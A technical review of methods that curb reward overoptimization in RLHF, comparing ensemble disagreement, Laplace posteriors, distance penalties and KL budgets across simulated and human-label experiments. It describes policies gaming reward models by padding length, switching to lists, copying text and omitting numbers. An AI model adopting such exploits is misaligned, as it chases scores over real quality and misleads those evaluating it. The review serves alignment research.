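| Policy | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 57.0–13.0 | 30.0–24.2 |
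| Mistral-7B | 50.7–15.9 | 33.3–27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2–17.0 | 31.6–27.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 62.4–16.8 | 32.0–26.0 |

The distance-penalized policy's consistent lead over the KL-penalized one on helpfulness suggests that the KL penalty was blocking good responses. But the tables include only one KL-penalized policy per model, and a smaller β might have closed the gap. On helpfulness prompts, the distance-penalized Llama2 policy beat the one trained with neither penalty by only 28.2 to 24.2, so most of its lead over the KL-penalized policy came from being restricted less. The distance penalty helped more on harmlessness prompts, where it beat no penalty by 39.2 to 16.3.

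Miao and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to mark responses that were repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the codes of the marked responses lay much further out than those of normal ones. Euclidean and cosine distance didn't separate the two groups. These failures are crude, and a fluent but confidently wrong answer might have an ordinary code.

Outliers in a standard reward model's features, by contrast, weren't a reliable sign of exploitation. This is a reason for caution about AdvPO, which uses such features. It doesn't directly contradict Zhang and colleagues' results, because they compared uncertainty with the gap between two reward models' scores, while Miao and colleagues relied on plots and GPT-4's labels.

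Compression can also hide unfamiliar responses. If a response differs from familiar ones only in ways the model has learned to discard, its code will look typical and D will stay small, so the estimate is distance-aware only for differences that compression preserves.

### The claimed link to pessimism

Miao and colleagues describe their penalty as theoretically equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning. Their argument assumes that the reward is linear in the code. Like Zhu and colleagues, they start with a set of plausible weights whose shape depends on the feature differences in the comparisons. If both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the reference policy, and codes average zero, the matrix of these differences is about twice Σ, the covariance matrix of the reference policy's codes. The worst-case reward over the set is then the usual score minus a constant times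 √(sᵀΣ⁻¹s), and measuring from μ instead of zero gives D.

The experiments didn't meet these conditions. Their reference policies learned from shared ChatGPT conversations, but the comparisons contained responses from a different language model. The layer that computes the score from the code isn't linear either. The derivation also finds the worst weights separately for each response, a more pessimistic choice that AdvPO avoids. Pessimism is a reasonable motivation for the penalty, but its guarantee doesn't apply to these experiments.

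### Spread of a posterior

Bayesian methods replace a single setting of the weights with a probability distribution over settings, called the posterior. Developers usually estimate it with the Laplace approximation. They train the reward model as normal, then measure H, the curvature of the loss around the trained weights. The approximate posterior is a normal distribution centered on the trained weights with covariance H⁻¹. It is wide in directions where the loss is flat, because the weights could change a lot in those directions without fitting the comparisons much worse.

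In the last-layer version, which *RewardUQ* includes in its comparison, each response's reward is normally distributed with mean φ̂ᵀe and variance eᵀH⁻¹e. The standard deviation is AdvPO's formula with H in place of M, so AdvPO's distance and the posterior spread are almost the same when only the last layer is uncertain. H suits preference data better because it uses feature differences and gives more weight to comparisons that the model predicts will be close.

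*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies the posterior to a response's advantage, which is its score minus the average for other responses to the same prompt. The sign of the advantage determines whether training makes the response more or less probable. An advantage of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 has a 16% chance of having the wrong sign. Replacing each advantage with its posterior mean gives the ordinary update, so the posterior has no effect unless developers add pessimism. The paper's main method uses the worst weights within a fixed distance of the trained ones. That distance is the same in every direction, regardless of how many comparisons bear on that direction.

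*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the reward model with LoRA, which trains small matrices added throughout the network, and applies the Laplace approximation to those matrices rather than only to the last layer. This gives each response's reward a normal distribution with mean r and variance Λ. The method then subtracts either k√Λ or kΛ from the score. The variance depends on how the score would change if any of the added weights changed, so it can reflect unusual properties of a response that don't show up in the final layer's features.

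One example of overoptimization shows how confident a reward model can be far from its training data. Asked to name a company that gives back to the community, a policy produced a long passage repeating phrases such as "ensure quality and quality". The reward model scored it 7.1 and the gold model −0.9. In tests that picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, the penalty grew with the number of responses, as a distance-aware estimate should, and the gold score improved. The two forms of penalty performed about equally well.

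Yang and colleagues improved their results further by combining their estimate with an ensemble. They assume that the members' errors are independent, so five members, each with a variance of 1, get a combined variance of 0.2. If the members share the same errors, the correct variance is still 1. The Laplace variance relies on a linear approximation around the trained weights, so it has the same weakness as AdvPO's estimate when a learned trend stops holding outside the data.

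Posterior methods also take compute to keep up to date. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) notes that computing the curvature takes a full pass over the comparisons, which is awkward when new ones keep arriving. The paper limits the calculation to about 512 parameters on top of a frozen language model and uses the uncertainty to choose which comparisons to ask people about.

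Training the network to output its own standard deviation takes less compute than a full ensemble. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) attaches several small output layers to one shared network. Each gives a mean and a standard deviation, and the one with the lowest standard deviation supplies the main score. But the predicted standard deviation is extrapolated from the same features as the mean, so nothing makes it rise on unfamiliar responses. Choosing the lowest one also favors whichever output layer is most overconfident.

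### Spread of human opinion

In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) aims to measure disagreement between people. His reward model uses fixed features from an 8-billion-parameter language model. For each of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and safety, it predicts 19 quantiles of the rating, from the 5th percentile to the 95th. To learn the 5th percentile, training penalizes overestimates 19 times as heavily as underestimates of the same size, so the best prediction is one that only 5% of ratings fall below. A second network uses the prompt to set the weight of each attribute.

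On RewardBench, a test of reward models, Dorka's model scored 91.2. A similar model that predicts a single value for each attribute scored 90.8, and the Bradley–Terry model that supplied the features scored 83.6. The small gap between the first two suggests that most of the improvement came from the attribute ratings, not the quantiles.

For policy training, Dorka replaces the average reward with the average of −exp(−λr), which gives low ratings extra influence. This ranks responses in the same order as the adversary's formula that Hahami and colleagues derived, with λ = 1/β. But the distribution now represents opinions, so the penalty falls on different responses. Consider three answers, with λ = 1:

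- Everyone rates a bland answer 1.5, and its score stays at 1.5.
- Half of a thousand people rate a contested answer 4 and half rate it 0. Its average is 2, but its score falls to 0.68.
- An exploit resembles answers that everyone liked, so the model predicts a rating of 3 with no spread. Its score stays at 3, though its true reward is 0.

The policy now prefers the bland answer to the contested one, even though the evidence for the contested one is excellent and its average rating is higher. The exploit still ranks first. Penalizing opinion spread therefore suppresses contested responses, but it suppresses unvalidated ones only when their predicted spread is also wide. Dorka's stated aim is to avoid answers that some users find very poor, which is a legitimate but different goal. The policy he trained this way had higher low quantiles than an ordinary one and about the same average, but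 his own reward model predicted these values, so they can't show whether the true reward improved.

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) learns a reward distribution for each response from comparisons instead of ratings. Comparisons make it hard to distinguish a small lead in average reward from a larger lead with a wider spread. With normal distributions, a 73–27 split between two responses fits both a one-point lead with no spread and a two-point lead with a combined variance of about 8. More comparisons can separate these explanations, but there are no comparisons for an unfamiliar kind of response.

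The method calculates a response's uncertainty from the overlap between reward distributions, which depends on their means as well as their widths. Two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 have an overlap of 1 if their means are equal, but only 0.14 if their means are 4 apart. An exploit that scores far above the other responses could therefore look certain. The paper reports that its estimate detects both epistemic uncertainty and human disagreement better than earlier methods do, and that penalizing it reduces overoptimization. But because the estimate mixes the two, the penalty will also lower the scores of answers that are well tested but that people disagree about.

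*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) represents ambiguity in human preferences as randomness in the code for each response, and the reward model's lack of knowledge as a distribution over the last layer's weights. In principle, developers could then penalize only the uncertainty about the weights.

### Pessimism without an uncertainty estimate

Some methods never calculate u. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu et al., 2025) fine-tunes the reward model to be pessimistic. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta et al., 2025) builds pessimism into the preference objective that the policy maximizes.

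A simple version of the idea changes the reward model so as to minimize

(policy's average score − reference responses' average score) + η · (loss on the comparisons)

The first part lowers the scores of whatever the policy currently produces, much as conservative Q-learning lowers the values of actions its network rates highly. The second part, weighted by η, penalizes any change that contradicts the comparisons. If only the last layer changes and the loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum, the policy's lead falls by gᵀH⁻¹g / η, where g is again the difference in average features and H is the curvature of the loss. This reduction is a variance penalty from the Laplace approximation, obtained without computing a variance.

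Unlike a straight-line formula, a fully fine-tuned network can depart from a learned trend outside the data. It could lower the score of a 5,000-word answer without changing its predictions for the 200-word answers that people compared. Whether it does so depends on the network having features that distinguish the two.

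## Experiments with a simulated true reward

Human judges would have to rate new responses at every stage of training to check whether a penalty falls on the responses that a reward model overrates. This is hard to do, so most tests use the design that Gao and colleagues introduced, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces the judges.

### Strengths and limits of the simulation

The gold model labels the comparisons used to train the smaller reward models, then scores the policy at intervals as it trains against them. This costs little compared with human labelling, so researchers can track the true reward through a whole training run, repeat the run with a different limit on drift, and control how many labels are wrong.

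The gold model also makes mistakes, so an answer that both it and the smaller models overrate counts as an improvement. Coste and colleagues print some answers to a question about the nearest airport to Seattle. A policy trained with PPO against a single reward model gave a rambling answer that repeatedly called Seattle-Tacoma International a "major hub". A policy trained with a variance penalty gave a tidier answer but put the airport 70 miles east of the city, and one trained on the ensemble's minimum put it 43 miles away. The airport is about 14 miles south of Seattle, but a gold model that can't detect these errors won't lower the answers' scores.

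Gold models are also more consistent than people, which Dai and colleagues list as a limitation of their simulation. Researchers often imitate human inconsistency by flipping some labels at random, but random flips are easier to overcome than many human mistakes. If the gold model scores answer A above answer B and 25% of labels are flipped, A still wins three comparisons in four, so a reward model with enough data will learn the right order. More data can't correct a consistent bias in the labels, and every member of an ensemble will learn it. The simulation is therefore a good test of errors from scarce or noisy data, but a poor test of biases that labellers share.

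### The first ensemble experiments

Coste and colleagues were the first to use this design to test ensembles against overoptimization. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and their reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. After fine-tuning on 10,000 demonstrations, the policy generated two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model labeled the better one. One version of the dataset kept these labels, and another flipped 25% of them. The five members of each ensemble trained on the same data, including the same flipped labels, and picked the better response in 60 to 75% of held-out pairs.

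The experiments compared a single reward model with the ensemble's mean, its minimum, and its mean minus a variance penalty. The single-model figures are averages over the five ensemble members, each used alone.

The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. With the 44-million-parameter reward models, the ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% without label noise and by up to about 75% with it. These percentages depend on where zero falls on the gold model's scale, so win rates are easier to interpret. With noisy labels, the response chosen by the mean rule scored higher under the gold model than a single model's choice 57.8% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty. Only the mean started to overoptimize with noisy labels, but at this size averaging produced most of the final gain, and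 the pessimism of the other two rules added very little.

The penalty made more difference in reinforcement learning. The table gives percentage win rates against a single reward model for the smallest and largest reward models with noisy labels.

| Reward model | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7 | 61.3 | 50.8 | 59.0 |
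| 1.3 billion | 72.3 | 73.8 | 56.2 | 63.1 |

The penalty added 1.5 to 3.6 points to the mean's win rate in best-of-n sampling and 7 to 8 points in PPO. The gain was probably larger in PPO because best-of-n can only choose among responses that the initial policy writes, while PPO can make the policy write responses it would almost never have produced before. If one member greatly overrates such a response, the mean rises too.

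Some of the single reward models led to overoptimization in best-of-n sampling and others didn't. The model with the highest loss on held-out comparisons was among those that didn't, so a developer couldn't have picked a safe model by its held-out loss. An ensemble can help only if its members have different flaws, and these did, even though they differed only in their random seeds.

### Comparison with a KL penalty

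Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization in PPO but didn't end it. When Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 to either rule, overoptimization stopped with no notable loss of gold score. Stopping it with a single reward model required a weight of 0.2, and the final gold score was much lower. At every KL weight they tried, the two pessimistic rules did at least as well as the single models did on average.

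For their main results with noisy labels, Coste and colleagues gave each method the KL weight that produced its best final gold score, which is a fairer test than comparing against one arbitrary weight. The best weight for the single model was also 0.01, although it still overoptimized at that setting. Responses from the policy with the variance penalty beat those from the single-model policies 63% of the time, so the penalty did better than the best KL weight they found for a single model. The errors in this setting came partly from random label noise.

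The result supports using both limits, with a much looser KL budget than a single reward model would need. It doesn't show that the uncertainty penalty can replace the KL budget. Choosing the KL weights also relied on the gold model, and a developer working with human labels has nothing equivalent to check against throughout training. The weight of the variance penalty seems to need less care, since most reasonable values worked.

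Coste and colleagues also extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps with the KL weight at 0.01. The ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best, from which the researchers conclude that early stopping is unnecessary. Some levelling off is expected in any run with a KL penalty, because training approaches a fixed policy that is best for the penalized problem. It is more informative that the gold score levelled off near its peak. The ensembles kept their advantage when 35% of the labels were wrong.

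The KL figures for PPO are estimates, calculated as half the average squared log-ratio between the two policies' probabilities. This estimate is accurate only for small changes, so the figures can be used to rank PPO runs by how far the policy moved, but they aren't comparable with the 8.4 nats for best-of-n.

### Disagreement during training

Coste and colleagues also recorded how much the ensemble members disagreed about the policy's responses during training. With clean labels, this variance started low. It grew almost threefold when the policy maximized the mean reward, but only a little with the variance penalty. With noisy labels, the variance started much higher and grew about 2.5 times when the policy maximized the mean, and about 20% with the penalty.

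Disagreement grew under the mean rule even though nothing in that rule encourages it, which is useful evidence that the uncertainty estimate rose on unfamiliar responses. As the policy drifted, it moved towards responses that some members scored much higher than others.

The nearly flat variance line under the penalty is weaker evidence, because training lowered the variance directly and would have kept it low even if it had nothing to do with the reward model's errors. The line shows that the penalty kept the policy among responses on which the members agree, but they may agree on a wrong score. Afrin and Shihab (2026) note in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that an error common to all members produces no disagreement. Only the gold score could reveal such an error. The gold score held up in these runs, so any errors the members shared were not large enough to undo the gains.

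The label noise may have made this outcome more likely. All the members saw the same flipped labels, yet they disagreed much more than members trained on clean labels. Random flips follow no pattern, so each member probably fitted them in its own way over five passes through the data. A variance penalty can detect the resulting errors because they differ between members.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides an action's estimated value by a factor that grows with disagreement, and reports that this cut reward hacking by 93.6%. The experiments use grid worlds and simulated robots, not language models. Singha builds the link between disagreement and error into the simulation. In the grid worlds, three artificial annotators rate each move, and one is five times as noisy on the trap squares as elsewhere, so an agent that avoids disagreement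 will also avoid the traps.

The reported results also conflict. Singha reports a gap of 3.2 between the agent's observed and true returns, but the listed returns, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1. An agent that wandered for all 40 steps, with a penalty of 0.1 per step, and never reached the goal would also have a true return of −4.0. The study therefore adds almost nothing to the case for penalizing uncertainty in language models.

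### Ensembles that share a network

*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds an ensemble of five reward models from one frozen language model. Each member adds its own small LoRA matrices, so the ensemble has less than 5% as many trainable parameters as the language model has parameters.

They argue that the KL penalty can add to the reward model's mistakes. For a single response, the KL term in the reward is −β · log(π/π₀), which is positive if the policy is now less likely than the reference policy to produce that response. If the policy samples a bad response of this kind and the reward model overrates it, the KL term raises the reward further. An uncertainty penalty would still lower the reward, provided the ensemble members disagreed.

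They first tested whether the members disagreed more about responses from overoptimized policies than about good ones, using summaries of Reddit posts. The policy had 1.3 billion parameters, the reward model 350 million and the gold model 6 billion. Disagreement in an ordinary LoRA ensemble rose rapidly over the first 50 nats of KL divergence, but then barely distinguished good responses from those of overoptimized policies, which lay roughly between 50 and 100 nats. A penalty based on it would have discouraged early improvement and done little to stop the later decline.

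Zhai and colleagues therefore added a training term that pushes the members apart. It stacks their LoRA matrices into one large matrix and favors a high nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, relative to its overall size. If the members were identical, the large matrix would have no more independent directions than a single member. With this term, disagreement grew gradually over the whole range. But the term makes the members' weights differ whether or not the data justify uncertainty, much like the term An and colleagues used in offline reinforcement learning.

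Maximizing the mean of this more diverse ensemble still led to overoptimization. In an experiment with four random seeds, subtracting the standard deviation from the mean stopped it. Both runs used the same kind of ensemble, so this is good evidence that the penalty made the difference. The full method also reached a higher gold score than ordinary RLHF at a lower KL divergence, as we would expect if the penalty limits drift according to the evidence for the reward. That comparison isolates the penalty less well, because the ordinary run used a single, fully fine-tuned reward model and a different form of KL penalty.

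The penalty lowered the score from the reward model even as the gold score improved. Zhai and colleagues suggest that the penalty keeps the policy away from unfamiliar responses, whether good or bad. They acknowledge that it may discourage good responses close to the training data too strongly.

They also report better results in question answering, with a different set-up. The reward model had 7 billion parameters and learned from human labels, while the gold model had only 3 billion and learned from a larger dataset. A fall in the gold score could mean that the policy got worse, that the gold model reflected different preferences from the labellers', or that it scored some answers wrongly.

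Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, used an ensemble whose members share almost all their parameters. Three output layers sit on a single network of 1.3 billion parameters, and the lowest of the three scores becomes the reward. With a gold model of 6.7 billion parameters and 25% of labels flipped, this gave gold scores similar to those from three separate reward models, and avoided the decline that a single reward model produced. They present the results only as curves averaged over three seeds, so a small difference between the two kinds of ensemble could easily go unnoticed. They used three members because they understood from earlier work that more would not help, but Coste and colleagues had found a noticeable gain from going from three members to four, and little from four to five.

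Ahmed and colleagues also found that an ensemble of three separate reward models prevented overoptimization only if each had made at least three passes through the comparisons; one pass wasn't enough. Members that start from the same pretrained model may need that long to become different, and when a quarter of the labels are wrong, some of what they learn in later passes is probably noise. If so, the ensemble's disagreement depends on how long its members trained as well as on how much evidence they had, and a penalty weight that suits one training schedule might be wrong for another.

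### Cleaner labels and larger models

*Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the ensemble experiments over a much wider range of label quality. They trained small reward models on fixed features from a 2-billion-parameter language model, which let them train and test 12,000 in one day without GPUs. The tests covered responses from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, 500 to 10,000 comparisons, and label error rates from about 5% to about 45%.

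Averaging ten reward models improved the results significantly, but the benefit was smaller when only about 5% of labels were wrong. Sun and colleagues credit the improvement to conservative modelling, but they used the plain average, which doesn't penalize disagreement. A simpler explanation is that averaging cancels some of each model's random error, and there is less of this error when the labels are cleaner. The replication therefore supports using ensembles to reduce noise, but it doesn't test whether penalizing disagreement helps.

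Dai and colleagues tested pessimistic ensembles with larger models. Their policy had 7 billion parameters, their reward models had 0.8, 1.1 or 2.7 billion, and their gold model had 8 billion. The gold model labelled 30,000 comparisons for training the reward models. Overoptimization still occurred with ensembles of four reward models, whether they used the minimum reward or a variance penalty, and it also occurred with PPO using a KL penalty.

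Dai and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score to errors that the ensemble members share on unfamiliar responses. That is plausible, but the score would rise and fall in much the same way if the members disagreed and the penalty was too small. The result doesn't contradict the success that Coste and colleagues had when they combined ensembles with a KL penalty, because Dai and colleagues treated the two as separate baselines. Coste and colleagues had also found that ensembles without a KL penalty reduce the decline but don't eliminate it.

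Dai and colleagues limit drift with their test of which tokens the preference data support. During policy training, their method gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and leaves supported tokens at their usual values. With all three sizes of reward model, the gold score was still rising at KL divergences beyond those where the scores of KL-penalized policies had begun to fall, even though Dai and colleagues tried several KL weights. With the conventional methods, the number of unsupported tokens per response increased sharply as overoptimization began.

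These runs are the most direct evidence from simulations that a limit that follows the validated region allows more useful drift than a KL budget does. But the method defines that region using the text of the preference data, not an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. It would not penalize a response made entirely of familiar tokens, even if the reward model had no good basis for scoring it.

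## Experiments with human preference data

Random label flips can't reproduce the biases that human labellers share. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models on human labels instead. The ensembles beat single reward models, but nearly all of the gain came from averaging the members' scores, and the policies still exploited errors that the members shared.

### Two kinds of ensemble and two evaluators

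The experiments covered three tasks:

- summarizing Reddit posts, using people's comparisons of summaries
- writing the next reply in a dialogue, using people's comparisons of replies
- summarizing news articles accurately, using a dataset on whether one text supports another

For each task, Eisenstein and colleagues used 25 reward models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), with five models from each pretraining run. A fine-tuning ensemble combines the five models from one pretraining run, while a pretraining ensemble combines models that each come from a different run.

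People labeled the training data, but two models judged the results. The first was a larger T5 model trained on the same data. It matched the human choice on 79.5% of held-out summary pairs, compared with 71.4% for the average 3-billion-parameter reward model. On dialogue the gap was smaller, 71.5% to 69.2%. Because this evaluator could share the reward models' biases, Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2 Large, a general language model that had not been trained on the comparisons. They prompted it to pick the better of two responses, eight times with the responses in each order, and used the majority answer.

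### Disagreement grew with drift

The reward models had similar accuracy on held-out data, so a developer could not use accuracy to choose between them. But their scores diverged on outputs selected for high scores. In the table, a 3-billion-parameter reward model picks the best of n summaries, and other reward models of the same size score its choice.

| Who scores the chosen summary | n = 1 | n = 8 | n = 64 |
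|---|---|---|---|
| The model that chose it | 0.67 | 2.16 | 2.88 |
| Models from the same pretraining run | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.63 |
| Models from other pretraining runs | 0.67 | 1.81 | 2.35 |

The chosen summaries improved by 2.21 points when scored by the model that chose them, by 1.96 when scored by other models from the same pretraining run, and by 1.68 when scored by models from different runs. A fine-tuning ensemble would therefore have revealed less than half of the gap that a pretraining ensemble did. Two models from the same run picked the same summary out of 64 in 43% of cases, compared with 26% for two models from different runs and less than 2% for random guessing.

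Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Every 2,000 training steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post from the policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings became less similar during training, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and pairs from different pretraining runs agreed less than pairs from the same run.

Disagreement therefore does rise as a policy leaves the labelled data, as an uncertainty penalty requires.

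### Averaging gave most of the gain

The next table gives win rates for best-of-n sampling with 3-billion-parameter reward models. A win means that the T5 evaluator scored the chosen response above one from the reference policy.

| Reward | Summaries, n = 64 | Dialogue, n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 78.8% |
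| Fine-tuning ensemble, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Pretraining ensemble, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

On summaries, averaging five fine-tunings added 2 points to the single model's win rate, and using five pretraining runs instead added another 2.7. The plain mean, which doesn't penalize disagreement, did best in every group. On dialogue, subtracting the standard deviation removed about half of the pretraining ensemble's advantage over a single model.

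The conservative rules beat the mean only on summarization with smaller reward models. With 220-million-parameter reward models, a pretraining ensemble won 72.1% of comparisons using the mean, 72.7% using the minimum and 73.1% using the mean minus the standard deviation.

These results fit the idea that an ensemble helps mainly by cancelling independent errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the members' errors average zero, a policy trained on the mean reward approaches the ideal one as the ensemble grows. But the experiments involved little drift, since choosing the best of 64 responses produces a KL divergence of only about 3.2 nats. Penalties should matter more in reinforcement learning, which moved the policies much further.

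For reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy at each of several KL weights. The table gives the T5 evaluator's average score for each method at its best weight. Scores are comparable only within a task.

| Reward | Summaries, 3B | Summaries, 770M | Summaries, 220M | Dialogue, 3B | Dialogue, 770M | Dialogue, 220M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.73 | 1.51 | −0.40 | 2.32 | 1.83 | 1.43 |
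| Fine-tuning, mean | 2.36 | 1.66 | −0.39 | 2.56 | 2.20 | 1.50 |
| Fine-tuning, mean minus standard deviation | 2.17 | 1.58 | −0.36 | 2.48 | 2.19 | 1.59 |
| Pretraining, mean | 2.37 | 2.04 | −0.34 | 2.65 | 2.29 | 1.75 |
| Pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 2.40 | 2.02 | −0.25 | 2.69 | 2.29 | 1.70 |

Every ensemble beat the single model when each used its best KL weight. The ensembles also worked with a weaker KL penalty. On dialogue with 3-billion-parameter reward models, the single model's results peaked at a weight of 0.025, while the ensembles' results kept improving as the weight fell to 0.01, the lowest tested.

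The uncertainty penalty contributed little. For pretraining ensembles, subtracting the standard deviation raised scores slightly in three columns, lowered them slightly in two and left one unchanged. For fine-tuning ensembles, it helped only with the smallest reward models.

The penalty didn't reliably help even when the KL budget was too loose, which is when it should be most useful. With 220-million-parameter reward models on dialogue, halving the KL weight from 0.05 to 0.025 cut the pretraining ensemble's score from 1.75 to 1.22 when the reward was the ensemble's mean, and from 1.70 to 0.64 when it was the mean minus the standard deviation. The penalty made the drop smaller for fine-tuning ensembles, but their score still fell from 1.59 to 0.24.

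PaLM 2 Large also rated the ensembles higher when it evaluated the results for the 3-billion-parameter reward models. In best-of-n sampling, single models did significantly worse on both tasks. Pretraining ensembles significantly outperformed fine-tuning ensembles on summaries but not on dialogue. In reinforcement learning, pretraining ensembles did at least as well as the alternatives at a lower KL divergence. However, PaLM 2 Large's ratings showed more overoptimization than the T5 evaluator's, with win rates that fell as KL divergence rose. An evaluator trained on the same comparisons as the reward models therefore seems to overrate the policies trained with them.

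On the news task, ensembles of either kind gave only small gains. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that all the reward models pushed the policy towards the same simple strategy of writing very short summaries.

### Exploits that the ensembles missed

Eisenstein and colleagues looked through the trained policies' responses for ways in which they had moved far from both the reference policy and the labelled data. They measured five such changes, using 770-million-parameter reward models and the mean of a pretraining ensemble:

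- About 8% of dialogue replies in the comparisons were in list format, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After training, the share was about 50%.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, although the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than those they rejected.
- A measure of how much those summaries copied from the post also doubled. People had shown only a slight preference for copying.
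- News summaries became much shorter.
- News summaries also left out most numbers, because a vague summary has less in it that could be wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles fail here because all the members give higher rewards to responses with these features. The evidence is strongest for length and for the missing numbers, where policies trained against each member separately changed in the same way. It is weaker for lists, because only three of the five members produced policies that used lists about half the time, so the other two may not have rewarded lists.

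They measured these changes in policies trained on the mean, so the results don't directly show that a penalty would have failed too. But in one of their examples, every member gave an above-average score to a wordy dialogue reply that doesn't answer the user.

### Why the members agree

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the failures to exploits that lie where the ensemble members agree. The members differ on responses that are hard to classify as better or worse, and the spread of their scores is a fair guide to uncertainty in those cases. But training can push the policy well past them, to responses that all the members score by extrapolating the same trend.

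Suppose five reward models have all learned that longer summaries are better. For every 100 extra characters, their scores rise by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between models. For 1,000 extra characters, the average gain is 10 points and the standard deviation is 1, ten times as large. The mean minus the standard deviation is still 9 points higher than for the original summary, so a policy trained on that score will keep making its summaries longer.

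Disagreement can therefore rise with drift without stopping it. A variance penalty would eventually stop the drift in this example, because the variance grows with the square of the extra length. But with a penalty weight of 1, the penalized score would keep rising until the summary was 5,000 characters too long.

The KL penalty doesn't correct such errors either, but it limits how far they can move the policy. Eisenstein and colleagues regard the penalty and ensembles as complementary.

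### Why simulations gave better results

In simulations by Coste and colleagues, a pessimistic ensemble with a small KL penalty stopped overoptimization, and penalizing variance clearly beat taking the mean in reinforcement learning. Several design differences could explain why the experiments with human labels had less favorable results.

The most important difference is probably the source of the labels. In the simulations, the gold model both labelled the comparisons and judged the policy, which left out the consistent biases that human labels can contain. Eisenstein and colleagues used two evaluators, and the one trained on the same labels as the reward models detected less overoptimization, which also suggests that the source of the labels matters.

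The studies also differed in training length. Eisenstein and colleagues trained every policy for 20,000 steps, until it had roughly converged at its KL weight. Coste and colleagues mostly followed a single run over 3,000 steps and recorded the score as the KL divergence grew. A policy partway through training may not yet have found the best exploit available at that divergence. Training length can't be the whole explanation, though, because the simulated ensembles remained effective when training continued to 10,000 steps.

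The penalties also differed. Coste and colleagues tried subtracting several multiples of the variance, while Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted one standard deviation. A larger multiple might have helped on human data, but it would also have penalized good responses more.

The two studies differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show how much each difference matters. A simulation could isolate the first difference by adding a consistent bias to the labels, such as a preference for longer responses, and then judging the policy with a gold model that lacks that bias.

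### Disagreement as a measure of error

An uncertainty penalty works only if disagreement within the ensemble is high where the reward model is wrong. Gleave and Irving tested this on human comparisons of summaries before anyone used ensembles to limit drift in language models. They reasoned that if disagreement shows what a reward model has not learned, labeling the comparisons with the most disagreement should be especially useful.

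An ensemble chose 4,096 comparisons to learn from out of about 93,000 unlabelled ones, picking each from 16 random candidates. Choosing the candidate with the highest variance did not significantly improve accuracy over choosing at random, and neither did two other selection rules. Similar methods had worked in simulated robotics and Atari games.

The selection rule might have been at fault, or all the comparisons might have been about equally useful. But disagreement was also only weakly correlated with error in Gleave and Irving's test with labels from a known model. Even the largest ensemble's disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error. Gleave and Irving concluded that the uncertainty estimates were largely to blame.

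Yet the ensemble's predicted probabilities were well calibrated. When it gave a summary a 70% chance of being preferred, people chose that summary about 70% of the time. The ensemble was therefore much better at predicting how divided people would be than at identifying its own mistakes.

Gleave and Irving blame the shared pretrained model for keeping the members of an ensemble alike, though staying close to it reduces the number of labels needed. They suggest training several language models from scratch. Eisenstein and colleagues later built ensembles this way, and their results support the diagnosis. The ensembles were more diverse and performed better, though all their members still learned from the same human comparisons.

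The weak correlation was measured on ordinary summaries that no policy had optimized. A penalty might still work if disagreement becomes more informative as the policy drifts.

### Tests on newer reward models

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) looked for this difference. They trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. On responses from the initial policy, the correlation between the two models' disagreement and the gold score was −0.05, so disagreement barely predicted quality. They then trained a policy to find responses that one reward model scored highly and the other scored very low. On those responses, the correlation was −0.70.

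They conclude that high disagreement is a useful warning but that penalizing disagreement throughout training may add noise. This fits the best-of-n results of Eisenstein and colleagues, where subtracting the standard deviation usually made results slightly worse at low drift. The −0.70 correlation warrants some caution because the paper uses the same symbol for the spread of the two scores and for a weighted difference between them. If the correlation is for the weighted difference, part of it may reflect the second model's ability to recognize bad responses.

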